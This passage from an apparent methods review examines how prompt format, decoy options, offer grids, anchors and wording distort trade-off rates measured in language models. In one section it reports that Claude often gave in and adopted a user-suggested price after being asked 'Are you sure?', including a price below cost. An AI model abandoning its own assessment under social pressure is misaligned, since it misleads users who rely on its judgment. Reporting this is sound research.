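| Kimi K2.5 | Alone | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Earlier answers in view | 0.56 | 0.53 | 11 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All together | 0.96 | 0.87 | 5 | 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | Alone | 0.16 | 0.17 | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | Earlier answers in view | 0.34 | 0.45 | 21 | 48 |
| GPT-5 nano | All together | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2 | 18 |

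When each amount was judged alone, even £1 got a fairly strong rating, and the rating for £12 was less than twice as high. The ratings grew almost in proportion to the amounts when they were judged together. A second experiment with stock-price movements showed the same pattern. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 when movements were judged alone, 0.52 to 0.68 when earlier ratings were visible, and 0.98 to 0.99 when movements were judged together.

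Part of the change could come from the format, because answering with a numbered list may encourage a model to spread out its ratings. But the format is probably not the full explanation, because in the middle condition the models still answered one question at a time and their ratings became more linear on average anyway. Individual runs varied a lot. Some were nearly linear, and in others the rating jumped at small amounts and then stayed flat.

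The two models seem to have produced straight-line ratings in different ways. Kimi's fitted rating for £12, the largest gain, is 50, the top of the scale. Range-frequency theory predicts this when only the range matters, which suggests that £12 would get a rating of about 25 if the gains ran up to £24. GPT-5 nano instead gave the amount itself as the rating, rounded to a whole number, in 25 of its 30 runs, so a £12 gain got +12 and a £12 loss got −12. A wider range would presumably not change those ratings. Straighter ratings therefore don't establish a range effect, because a model that copies the amounts also produces them.

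The ratings also differed from the models' choices. When nine models rated each sum on its own, eight generally rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. But when the same models chose between a gamble and a sure amount, with each choice in a separate prompt, their λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 and was between 1.03 and 1.19 for seven of the nine. Estimates for people are usually around 2. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always puts one outcome beside another, so it resembles the joint ratings more than the separate ones.

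The choices provide one of the few measures of how far a trade-off rate moves when a model can see the other questions. Kimi's λ was 1.07 when it saw each choice alone, 1.18 when it could also see its earlier answers, and 1.28 when it saw all the choices in one list, a shift factor of 1.19 from first to last. GPT-5 nano's λ stayed between 1.00 and 1.04. These estimates use all the choices, including those with only losses, so they also reflect how consistently each model chose among losses. Even so, Kimi's λ changed only slightly, while the shape of its ratings changed completely. Ratings are a poor guide to how far a switch point would move because, unlike choices, they have to fit a scale with fixed ends.

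### A third option that is worse than both

Options other than stakes can also affect the model's choice. The useless third portfolio that Buchanan and Foster added changed the model's odds of choosing one of the other two portfolios over the other. Each menu was in a separate session, so the model could only be responding to the options in front of it.

By the same rough conversion as before, the effect ranges from about 0.4 percentage points of return for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 6.6 for Gemma 2 9B, with a median close to 3. The portfolios' returns ranged from 2% to 18%, so for several models a useless option affected choices as much as a substantial difference in return.

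According to Buchanan and Foster, the change in strength mattered only when the model was close to indifferent. This is a concern for anyone measuring a trade-off rate, because a switch point is by definition a point of indifference. It should matter little for predicting which of two very different portfolios a model would pick.

The published index can't show how far a rate would move, because it records the size of each change in log-odds but not the direction. If adding the third portfolio shifted choices towards the riskier original in half the menus and towards the safer one in the rest, the changes could cancel out in the fitted rate. Range-frequency theory doesn't predict a direction either. The third portfolio extends the range of returns downwards and the range of risks upwards, so the original portfolios' differences in return and risk should both seem smaller. Which difference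 shrinks more depends on how low the third portfolio's return is and how high its risk is.

Buchanan and Foster suspect that the changes in odds are linked to position bias, because models such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 14B did badly on both tests. The link is loose, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an extreme position bias but one of the smaller changes in odds, and Gemma 2 9B had a weak position bias but one of the largest changes.

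### When the grid distorts the estimate

Even when a model sees only one question at a time, its switch point may lie beyond the last offer. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty costs money. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When the models answered without reasoning, they favoured the honest option in about 80% of cases, although less strongly as the cost rose. Yuan and colleagues didn't estimate switch points, but many of those estimated from these data would probably lie above $100,000, and more still when the models reasoned first, since this made them more honest.

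If a model has not switched by the top offer of $100,000, we know only that its switch point is higher, which statisticians call a censored observation. Recording it as exactly $100,000 makes the average depend on the grid of offers. Suppose a model's true switch points in three dilemmas are $20,000, $200,000 and $2 million, with a geometric mean of $200,000. If the offers stop at $100,000, the recorded values are $20,000, $100,000 and $100,000, and their geometric mean is about $58,000. If the offers stop at $1 million, it is about $159,000. The shift factor between the two grids is 2.7, even though the model's answers to the shared offers are identical. Leaving out the dilemmas without a switch also distorts the average, because it keeps only the dilemmas with lower switch points. A statistical model that treats the censored values as "above the top offer" avoids both mistakes, though it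 must assume something about how far above they lie.

The spacing of the offers also affects the measured switch point. Five evenly spaced offers from $10 to $1,000 are $10, $257.50, $505, $752.50 and $1,000. A model that accepts $20 or more rejects the first and accepts the second, and the midpoint between them is $134, nearly seven times too high. With logarithmic spacing, the offers are roughly $10, $32, $100, $316 and $1,000. The same model switches between $10 and $32, and the geometric midpoint is $18. Even spacing is more precise near the top, where it places a switch point of $600 between $505 and $752.50 instead of between $316 and $1,000. But logarithmic spacing limits the error to the same ratio across the range, in this case a factor of 1.8. With the 9.6% steps in the study of waiting and walking, the limit is about 5%.

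If the model can see all the offers, their spacing can also affect its answers. The logarithmic and even grids have the same ends, but $100 is the middle offer on the logarithmic grid, while four of the five offers on the even grid are larger. Decision by sampling therefore predicts that $100 will seem like more money on the logarithmic grid.

Coarse steps cause a further error when an offer falls exactly on the point of indifference. A risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the average payoff, values a 50% chance of $20 the same as a sure $10. If the sure amounts rise in $1 steps and the chooser breaks ties in favour of the sure amount, it gambles when offered $9 and takes the money when offered $10. The researcher records the midpoint, $9.50, which looks like slight risk aversion. If ties went to the gamble, the recorded value would be $10.50. With $5 steps and ties going to the sure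 amount, the switch would fall between $5 and $10, and the recorded value would be $7.50, a quarter too low.

Language models do break ties in this way. In the gambling experiment by Marks and Vollberg, most models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of cases where it was worth the same on average as the sure amount. On the whole-dollar grid, that would put the average estimate between $9.60 and $9.90. The pattern is clearer in the stock-trading experiment, where the models in three sets of runs made identical choices and never bought a stock whose possible gain equalled its possible loss. Any λ slightly above 1 would reproduce that tie rule, so the fitted value of 1.106 is not good evidence of mild loss aversion, and Marks and Vollberg warn against interpreting it.

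Exact ties are common when both options involve the same good, such as 100 lives in one country against 100 in another, but unlikely when a model trades money against waiting, since no offer is obviously equal to an hour. A model that always breaks these ties in favor of the same group can seem to value that group more highly. With amounts of 10, 100 and 1,000, the apparent trade-off rate could be as high as the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

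Fitting a curve avoids relying on midpoints, but the curve may have to extend past the data to reach the switch point. Suppose the offers for an hour's wait run from $1 to $10, and a model accepts $5 in 6% of answers and $10 in 20%. A logistic curve in the logarithm of the offer and one in plain dollars can both pass through these two points, but the first puts the switch point at $20 and the second at $15. Between $1 and $10 the curves never differ by more than 2 percentage points, so 50 answers per offer couldn't tell them apart. Adding an offer of $30 would, because the first curve predicts 69% acceptance there and the second 98%.

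## Does the first value shown pull the rate towards it?

In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an exact estimate. People who saw high numbers gave higher estimates, even though they could see the number was random. Psychologists call this anchoring.

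An anchor can enter the measurement of a trade-off rate in three ways. The prompt may contain a number that has nothing to do with the choice, such as a flight number. An adaptive search, which picks each offer based on the previous answer, has to start with some amount. And if the researcher asks several questions in one conversation, the earlier amounts and answers stay in the model's context. Asking each question in a new conversation removes the earlier ones from the context, but it doesn't remove an irrelevant number in the prompt itself.

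### Orderly prices at an arbitrary level

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase. On average, students with digits in the top fifth would pay $56 for a cordless keyboard and those in the bottom fifth would pay $16, a shift factor of 3.5.

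The relative prices were much steadier. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball. At average prices, the keyboard was worth between 1.6 and 2.3 trackballs in each fifth of the students, with no clear trend. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the prices are consistent with one another but their overall level comes from an arbitrary number.

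Their next experiment used something with no market price. They played 132 students an unpleasant sound for 30 seconds, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. A third group was asked neither question. All the students then named the smallest payment they would accept for sounds lasting 10, 30 and 60 seconds. On average, students asked for 40 cents after the 10-cent question, 60 cents after the 50-cent question, and 44 cents after neither. All three groups asked for more for longer sounds, in about the same proportions, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

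Orderly answers are therefore weak evidence that their overall level is right. A model's price for waiting could rise smoothly with the length of the wait even if its price for the first hour came from a number in the prompt.

The proportions were less stable when students bid against each other in an auction. Those who had first considered 10 cents bid 24 cents for the shortest sound and 67 cents for the longest, a ratio of 2.8. Those who had considered $1 bid 47 cents and $2.11, a ratio of 4.5.

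In a version with sounds ten times as long, the anchor was a dollar amount made from each student's social security number. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average to listen, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. The students then ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus, and the anchor had no detectable effect on its rank. An anchor in dollars may therefore distort the price of a good without changing how people compare it with other goods, although a ranking is coarse and could miss a moderate shift.

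In this version, earlier questions also affected the prices. Some students priced the sounds from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest. They priced the middle sound at $5.56 if they had just priced the shorter one and $3.65 if they had just priced the longer one. When the longest and shortest sounds were each priced first, the longest was priced at only 1.4 times the shortest. Within a single group, that ratio was 1.9 in one order and 2.6 in the other. The students seem to have started near the anchor whatever the length of the sound, and then adjusted from their own first price.

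### How much weight does the anchor get?

A simple model treats the measured rate as a weighted average, on a log scale, of the anchor and the rate that the chooser would show without it:

log r = (1 − w) log t + w log a

Here r is the measured rate, t the unanchored rate, a the anchor and w the anchor's weight. A weight of 0 means that the anchor has no effect, and a weight of 1 means that the chooser simply repeats it. Subtracting the equation for a low anchor from the one for a high anchor removes t:

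w = log(rhigh / rlow) / log(ahigh / alow)

Suppose a model prices an hour's wait at $40 when the prompt mentions $10, and at $160 when it mentions $1,000. If each rate equals anchor^w × t^(1−w), where w is the anchor's weight and t is the unanchored rate, then w = log 4 / log 100 = 0.30, because the rates differ by a factor of 4 and the anchors by a factor of 100. For the low anchor, 40 = 10^0.30 × t^0.70. Since 10^0.30 is about 2, t^0.70 is about 20, and the unanchored rate is about $73.

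*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* calls the same ratio of logarithms the log anchoring index and calculates it separately for irrelevant and informative anchors. In the waiting question, a flight number is irrelevant and should have a weight of 0, but the sum paid to another passenger is informative and may reasonably have some weight.

The calculation assumes that both anchors have the same weight, that neither changes the unanchored rate, and that the pull is proportional on a log scale. A third anchor can test these assumptions. In the example, the formula predicts a rate of $80 for an anchor of $100. If the measured rate is $120 instead, the weight is 0.48 between $10 and $100 but only 0.12 between $100 and $1,000. No single weight fits all three rates, so the estimate of $73 is no longer justified. Measuring the rate with no anchor in the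 prompt is a more direct check.

The first noise experiment fails that check. The averages after the 10-cent and 50-cent questions imply a weight of 0.25 and an unanchored price of 63 cents, but the students with no anchor asked for only 44 cents. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for more than 50 on average. A pull from 44 towards 50 can't produce an average above 50. Perhaps some students turned down the 50 cents and then asked for more to be consistent. Chance differences between the groups may also have contributed.

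The formula also implies that if one anchor pulls the prices of goods X and Y separately, the ratio between them shrinks from tX/tY to (tX/tY)^(1 − w). With a weight of 0.30, a good worth ten units of another would appear to be worth about five. In the noise experiment, the ratios were about the same with and without an anchor, so the students probably set one price and scaled the others from it. A language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation has no first price to scale from, so its ratios are more likely to shrink if every prompt contains the anchor.

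### Where an adaptive search begins

Economists found this problem in surveys that ask whether people would pay a certain amount for something, such as cleaner water, and then ask again with a higher or lower amount. The first and second answers often imply different values. Herriges and Shogren (1996) tried to explain why in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*. They modelled the opening amount as an anchor, simulated the bias it could cause, and applied the model to a survey in Iowa.

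Suppose a household would pay $50, the survey first asks about $20, and the anchor's weight is 0.30. The household says yes to $20, but seeing that amount lowers its valuation to $38, so it says no to $40. Without a correction for anchoring, these answers put its valuation between $20 and $40, below the true $50.

When people consider several amounts, the first can affect their answer more than the latest. Ariely and colleagues had 44 students consider 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different sounds, in rising or falling order. When they priced the last sound, students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average. Those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just considered 90. A search that starts far from the right value may therefore bias the answer even if it ends close to that value.

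A language model could show the same effect if the whole search takes place in one conversation. If each offer opens a new conversation, the model's context contains only the current amount. That amount could still act as an anchor, but under the formula it doesn't move the switch point. For an offer of x, the model's valuation of the hour becomes t^(1 − w) × x^w, and x exceeds this valuation exactly when x exceeds t. The pull only flattens the response curve, multiplying its slope by 1 − w.

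The opening amount can still bias the estimate through the stopping rule. Suppose a model has a switch point of $20 and a slope of 2. One search starts at $5 and doubles the offer until the model accepts, while another starts at $80 and halves it until the model refuses. The researcher records the geometric midpoint between the last two offers. (If the model accepts $5 or refuses $80 immediately, the recorded value is half a step below $5 or above $80.) The first search gives $16 on average and the second $25, a shift factor of 1.6. The model in this example has no memory and no anchor. The estimates differ because the rising search gives it several chances to accept a low offer by accident, and the falling search gives it several chances to refuse a high one.

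### Irrelevant numbers and factual questions

Most anchoring experiments on language models use factual questions. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 60 questions in which the model first had to compare the answer with an anchor, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. Another 40 questions opened with an unrelated number, such as the result of a slot machine. They asked most models each question 100 times per condition.

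A question counted as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and large enough. For the comparison questions, the gap between the median answers had to exceed 40% of the gap between the anchors. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B, which reasoned before answering, to 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. GPT-4o was anchored on 27.3% of questions overall, but on 36.7% of the comparison questions and only 12.8% of those with an unrelated number.

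These shares can't be converted into shift factors. The 40% threshold is based on differences rather than ratios, so a large proportional shift can fall below it when the anchors are far apart. With anchors of $10 and $1,000, the invented prices of $40 and $160 would give a share of only 12%, even though the price quadrupled.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured anchoring in six small models by calculating the probability each gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than by sampling answers. The two anchors were 55 points apart. The higher anchor usually raised the average answer, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. The study also removed parts of the prompt in every combination to estimate how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. That contribution didn't always change in the same direction as the average answer, so a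 larger shift in the average doesn't prove that the model relied more on the anchor.

Two studies looked for the anchoring effect inside the models. Huang and colleagues corrupted the prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, then restored parts of the model's original internal activity to see which parts brought back its original answer. On ten anchored questions, activity at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only in the early layers.

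*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) tested two Qwen and two Llama models on 100 factual questions, each with nine numerical answers to choose from. Some prompts began with a slot-machine result, and the matching controls had a string of Xs in place of the number. In all four models, high numbers raised the average answer and low numbers lowered it, by 2% to 20% of the range of the answers offered. The location of the anchoring pathways within the network depended on the model.

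They then ranked the connections inside each model by how strongly they shifted its output between the correct answer and the anchor. The most influential connections were in the earlier layers of Llama but in the middle and later layers of Qwen. Within each model, about two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for high and low anchors. One correction might therefore work for both kinds of anchor in a given model, but it would probably need adjusting for another model family.

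None of the simple remedies that Huang and colleagues tried removed the effect. The table gives the share of questions that remained anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Asking the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Supplying background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Letting the model revise its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Training on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
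| Contrasting early and final layers | 37.5–38.5% | 38.0–40.0% |
| Two-stage reasoning | 24.7% | 40.8% |

A change of two or three percentage points is only two or three questions out of about 100. Two-stage reasoning, in which the model first set a standard for its answer and then applied it, clearly helped Llama on the comparison questions, where the share fell from 38.3% to 19.0%. It didn't help either model with unrelated numbers.

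### Suggested prices and opening offers

Prices are closer to trade-off rates because no single answer is correct. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) collected 350,000 recommendations for the launch price of a T-shirt. The prompt described the shirt, its costs, the target profit margin and competitors' prices. Most versions also included a price suggested by one of seven named sources, from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey.

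Without a suggestion, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended $63.71 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini $56.97. Because these unanchored prices are known, w can be estimated separately for each suggestion. The table shows averages over the seven sources, and the weights are calculated from the published averages.

| Suggestion to Claude | Claude's price | w | Suggestion to GPT | GPT's price | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
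| $10 | $63 | 0.01 | $10 | $52 | 0.06 |
| $30 | $59 | 0.09 | $26 | $49 | 0.20 |
| $52 | $58 | 0.43 | $47 | $52 | 0.43 |
| $78 | $70 | 0.47 | $70 | $68 | 0.89 |
| $100 | $69 | 0.18 | $90 | $75 | 0.59 |
| $160 | $69 | 0.09 | $160 | $70 | 0.20 |
| $1,000 | $64 | 0.00 | $1,000 | $63 | 0.03 |

The weight on the suggested price falls sharply as the suggestion moves away from the model's own price, so the assumption of a constant weight fails. A researcher who tested Claude only with $10 and $1,000 would conclude that anchors hardly affect it. With $52 and $78, the same formula gives a weight of 0.45 and an unanchored price of $64, which almost exactly matches Claude's own price.

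For GPT, even suggestions close to its unanchored price give a poor estimate of that price. Suggestions of $47 and $70 imply an unanchored price of $65, but the actual price is $57. One reason is that mentioning a suggestion seems to raise GPT's price, apart from any pull towards the suggested value. A suggestion of $58, close to GPT's own average, raised its price to $60.52, which a pull towards $58 can't explain.

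The largest shift factor between any two suggestions in the table is 1.2 for Claude and 1.5 for GPT. These shifts are only partly artifacts, because a colleague's or consultant's view is relevant advice. Claude partly treated it as advice, lowering its price by $7.92 when McKinsey suggested $52 and by $2.66 when an intern did.

The timing of the suggestion made a bigger difference. In another version, Cohen and Hage-Youssef let the model recommend a price first, then asked "Are you sure?" and repeated the suggestion. Claude adopted suggestions of $52 and $78 exactly in more than 97% of conversations, compared with 23% and 15% when the suggestion came before its first answer. After up to five challenges, it adopted $160 in 83% of conversations but $10, which is below the shirt's production cost, in 13%. GPT adopted nearby suggestions in about 30% of conversations after one challenge and almost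 never adopted distant ones.

The follow-up both suggested a number and expressed doubt about the first answer, so the design can't separate anchoring from a tendency to give in. Claude's answers suggest that it often gave in. When the suggested number was plausible but far from Claude's original price, Claude usually either adopted it exactly or stayed near the original, with few answers in between, so an average weight on the suggestion describes its answers poorly.

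Negotiations similarly mix anchoring with tactics. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran 322 simulated sales per condition in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* and told some sellers to open above their target price. They scored the final price on a scale where 0 is the seller's minimum and 1 is the seller's target. High opening offers raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.98 when GPT-4o played both sides, and from 0.15 to 0.78 for Llama 3. Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced the scores only to 0.92 and 0.59.

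In one apartment sale, the opening offer rose by $200, from $2,550 to $2,750, but the final price rose by $300, from $2,150 to $2,450, so the seller probably also bargained harder after the opening offer. Reasoning models gave mixed results as buyers. Without a warning, OpenAI's o1 lost about as much to the tactic as GPT-4o, but QwQ, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5, lost much less than Qwen2.5 itself. With a warning, o1 lost less than GPT-4o, and QwQ lost nothing on average.

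### Are values easier to anchor than facts?

We might expect an anchor to influence a model's answers about values more than its answers about facts, because questions about values have no correct answer. The range of plausible answers is also less limited. A model can reject a price of $10 for a shirt that costs $12 to make, but nothing comparable limits how many dollars an hour of pain is worth, or how many lives in one country are worth one life in another.

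Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models resist anchors when they are confident and follow them when they are unsure, whether or not they are right. A model may hold a firm view about a value and still be undecided at its switch point, where an anchor is most likely to change its choice.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef provide some evidence against a large difference. They made the shirt's costs and margin vague, or left out the target margin and the cost of finding customers. Suggestions about 20% above or below the model's usual price then moved the average recommendation only slightly more or less than they had with the original prompt. But the researchers kept competitors' prices in the prompts and didn't test extreme suggestions, which missing information should make harder to reject.

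The loss-aversion experiment by Yechiam and Tarabeih comes closest to testing anchoring of a trade-off rate. Models first read a published human average, and the results correspond to a weight on that average of 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for Qwen. These weights are poor estimates of ordinary anchoring because the models were instructed to rely only on the text containing the average.

In a forced choice, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. When Owusu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nine answers to choose from, its answers moved towards both the high and the low anchor on 66% of questions. With two answers, this happened on only 2% of questions, and high anchors lowered the model's average answer by 42% of the range. Choosing between two numbers differs from accepting or refusing an offer, but researchers can't assume an anchor will pull a yes-or-no choice towards itself.

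The evidence makes some anchoring of values likely, especially when the anchor looks like advice, but it gives no usable estimate of how far an irrelevant number moves a switch point. A researcher could measure this by putting different flight numbers in the same waiting question, fitting a curve for each, and comparing the switch points with the one from a prompt without a flight number.

### One decision or a sequence of them?

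Earlier answers can become anchors for later ones, and *TPvG* (Zhang, Yu and Liu, 2026) appears to show a large effect of this kind. The study adapted a laboratory experiment in which people could give up money to reduce the electric shocks another person received, and tested 11 models on five versions of it. Two versions asked for a single decision, and three asked for a series of decisions with the earlier ones visible. On average, the models kept £6.03 more in the series versions than in the single-decision ones.

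| Model | Kept, single decision | Kept, series | Kept, series with the other person's reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | £0.00 | £8.14 | £3.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | £0.00 | £7.65 | £6.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | £0.00 | £10.00 | £1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | £0.00 | £0.00 | £0.00 |
| Average of all 11 | £0.36 | £7.28 | £4.86 |

Anchoring is probably not the main explanation. It could keep later decisions close to the first one, but it doesn't explain why the first decision in a series should be more selfish than a single decision.

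The question also changed, from "What would you choose to do?" in the single-decision versions to how much the model would spend in each trial in the series. The first wording seems to have produced all-or-nothing answers. Llama 3.1 8B's average of £4.00 and spread of £8.43 are exactly what ten runs would give if two kept £20 and eight kept nothing. Asking for an amount makes a compromise easier, and Qwen2.5 14B's steady £10.00 would be an even split of £20.

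The models also responded to new information during the series. They kept £2.46 less on average when the prompt described the other person's hand movements after each shock than in the closest version without those descriptions. A strong pull from earlier answers would have limited this difference, but the descriptions started early and could have affected the first decisions too.

Earlier answers in a conversation don't always shift a model's later ones much. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated their confidence over five turns of a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less confident, mainly on open-ended questions, where its average fell from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. Confidence is not a trade-off rate, but these results don't support the idea that a longer conversation shifts every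 model's answers in the same direction.

A researcher could test this directly in the harm game by asking the per-trial question once in a fresh conversation and comparing the answer with the first decision in a series. This would measure the effect of announcing a series. Replacing the model's earlier decisions with higher or lower amounts would then show whether earlier answers pull the next one towards them. To get a trade-off rate from either comparison, the researcher would also have to vary how much pain each pound prevents.

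## How large are the shifts beside the rates themselves?

Whether a shift factor of 1.5 is alarming or trivial depends on what we compare it with. The most basic comparison is with how much the rate changes when the researcher asks exactly the same questions again. The shifts from stating who dies easily exceed this variation, since Mazeika reported almost none between runs. But this comparison only shows whether a shift is real, not whether it is large. Random error shrinks as answers accumulate, so with enough answers even a 1% shift would stand out.

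When the two goods are of the same kind, such as lives in two countries, we can also compare the shift with the rate's distance from 1, where the model values both equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's rate was 1 for lives in different countries once the model could give a neutral answer. This comparison is useless for euros per hour of waiting, where 1 has no special meaning because the number depends on the unit of time. For example, 20 euros per hour is the same price as about 0.33 euros per minute.

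The remaining way to judge the size of the shifts is to compare them with the differences between models. This comparison matters to anyone who wants to say that one model values a user's time more than another does.

The same artifact can look large or small depending on what it is compared with. Suppose a rewording lowers a rate from 6 to 4, repeated runs differ by 5%, and the highest rate among several models is 50 times the lowest. On a log scale, the shift is about eight times the variation between runs, 23% of the distance from 6 to 1, and 10% of the gap between the highest and lowest models. If the rate had started at 1.2, the same proportional shift would have lowered it to 0.8 and reversed which group the model seemed to favour.

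### What six models charge for an hour's wait

Cedro and colleagues' study of waiting, walking, hunger and pain allows two of these comparisons, though it tested models from 2024. In the waiting scenario, the user has arrived for an appointment and can get part of the price back by agreeing to a delay. The user has nothing else to do that day and can sit in a waiting room with snacks and a toilet. Each model answered yes or no to every offer five times, giving 500 answers per price.

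Cedro and colleagues then tested ten variations of the prompt. They had the model reason first, wrote the request in the first person, gave the user's gender as male or female, said the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser, and translated the prompt into French, Dutch and Chinese. The table gives the price of a 60-minute wait in euros. The fourth column covers the baseline and the seven English variations.

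| Model | Baseline | First person | Lowest to highest in English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | under 0.10 to 1.19 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 to 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 1.51 to 4.41 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 2.49 to 8.90 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
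| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 0.55 to 31.98 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 6.51 to 12.60 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

Random error explains little of these shifts. Cedro and colleagues resampled the recorded answers 2,000 times and refitted the curve each time. The baseline prices of the four models with the highest prices varied by only about 5% to 11%. Resampling can't show what a new run would produce, but GPT-4o's price fell by more than half when the prompt switched to the first person, much more than this variation.

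Not every change in the table is an artifact. GPT-4o's highest price in English was for a wait to see a lawyer, and Mixtral's was for a wait to see a doctor. An assistant might reasonably put a higher price on delaying a medical appointment. Differences by gender are harder to justify. Gemini's price was €0.76 for a male user's hour and €0.30 for a female user's. For most models, though, the two prices were closer to each other than to the baseline, so mentioning a gender affected the price more than which gender it was.

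The first-person version comes closest to a pure rewording, though its opening asks for help with a decision, while the baseline tells the model that the user relies on it for all decisions. Prices typically shifted by a factor of 2.3, rising for Gemini and DeepSeek and falling for the other four models. The shifts nearly cancel when averaged over the six models on a log scale, leaving a factor of 1.06, so a study that reported only this average would have missed the effect.

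The first-person rewording also narrowed the spread between models. In the baseline, Claude's rate was 55 times Gemini's, but in the first person the highest rate was only about 7 times the lowest. Claude still had the highest rate and Gemini and Llama the lowest, but DeepSeek moved from third-lowest to second-highest. Much of the apparent difference between these models therefore depends on how the question is worded.

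Translation had the largest effects. It raised the price in 16 of 18 cases, and the price for Llama, the steadiest model in English, rose from €0.96 in English to over €1,000 in Chinese. Cedro and colleagues doubt that the models were inferring a local cost of living, since the prices don't follow it. Llama's result in Chinese may reflect a tendency to answer "no" rather than a price. Either way, its stability across seven English variations did not predict its behaviour in Chinese.

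The differences between models also depended on the inconvenience, and no model consistently required more or less money than the others across all four. GPT-4o required less than half as much as Claude to accept the wait, but 2.6 times as much for a five-kilometre walk and 31 times as much for an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance. Mixtral accepted 10 cents for the user to go hungry for an hour but refused €1,000 for the shock.

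Some answers don't fit any price. In at least one scenario, every model rejected or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience, and models that turned it down often explained that the offer was suspicious. While debugging, Cedro and colleagues found an offer that Gemini accepted or refused depending on a single space in the prompt, even at a temperature of 0. This is only one case, and any model has to switch between refusing and accepting at some offer, so we can't infer much from it about how far the price would move.

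### Hotel rooms: the order holds better than the amounts

Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms in each of their 240 pairs and got a second estimate of every rate. The table shows both estimates in Hong Kong dollars, with the values from the earlier survey of human guests.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511, 193 | 116, 365 | 264, 241 | 771 |
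| Each higher floor | 8, 28 | 11, 4 | 11, 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874, 1,529 | 1,349, 1,473 | 849, 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325, 517 | 304, 211 | 165, 157 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287, 1,259 | 377, 378 | 128, 190 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616, 1,234 | 712, 747 | 439, 403 | 122 |

All the rates were positive in both orders, so the models favored the better room and the lower price. Club access was worth the most in all six estimates, and a refundable booking came second in five. The amounts were less stable. The median shift factor, counting shifts in either direction, was 1.4 for Llama, 1.3 for GPT-4o and 1.1 for Gemini, but the largest was above 3 for both Llama and GPT-4o.

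Such a shift obscures the differences between models for the view but not for the smartphone. The three models' values for the view, averaged over both orders, ranged from HK$240 to HK$352, a factor of 1.5, so a threefold change from swapping the rooms is larger than the gap between models. Their average values for the smartphone differed by a factor of 8, and swapping the rooms changed them by at most a factor of 1.5. We can be fairly confident that Llama values the phone more than Gemini does, but not that it values the view more.

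Part of the order effect may be estimation error. Each rate comes from only 240 answers, and in the first order GPT-4o's weights on the view and the floor were too small to distinguish from zero. Using a second random set of pairs also changed some of the rates for GPT-4o and Llama, especially for the floor. Repeating the same 240 questions at a temperature of 0 would hide this error, because the model would give almost the same answers. A fair measure of run-to-run variation therefore requires drawing new pairs.

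The other checks gave similar results. Across three paraphrases, Gemini's rates stayed close together, GPT-4o's varied more, and some of Llama's turned negative. Showing prices in US dollars kept most rates similar to the originals, although GPT-4o overtook Llama as the model that valued club access most, and one of Llama's estimates for a higher floor became negative. Raising the temperature to 0.7 didn't change the rates much on average, but Llama's again varied the most between runs.

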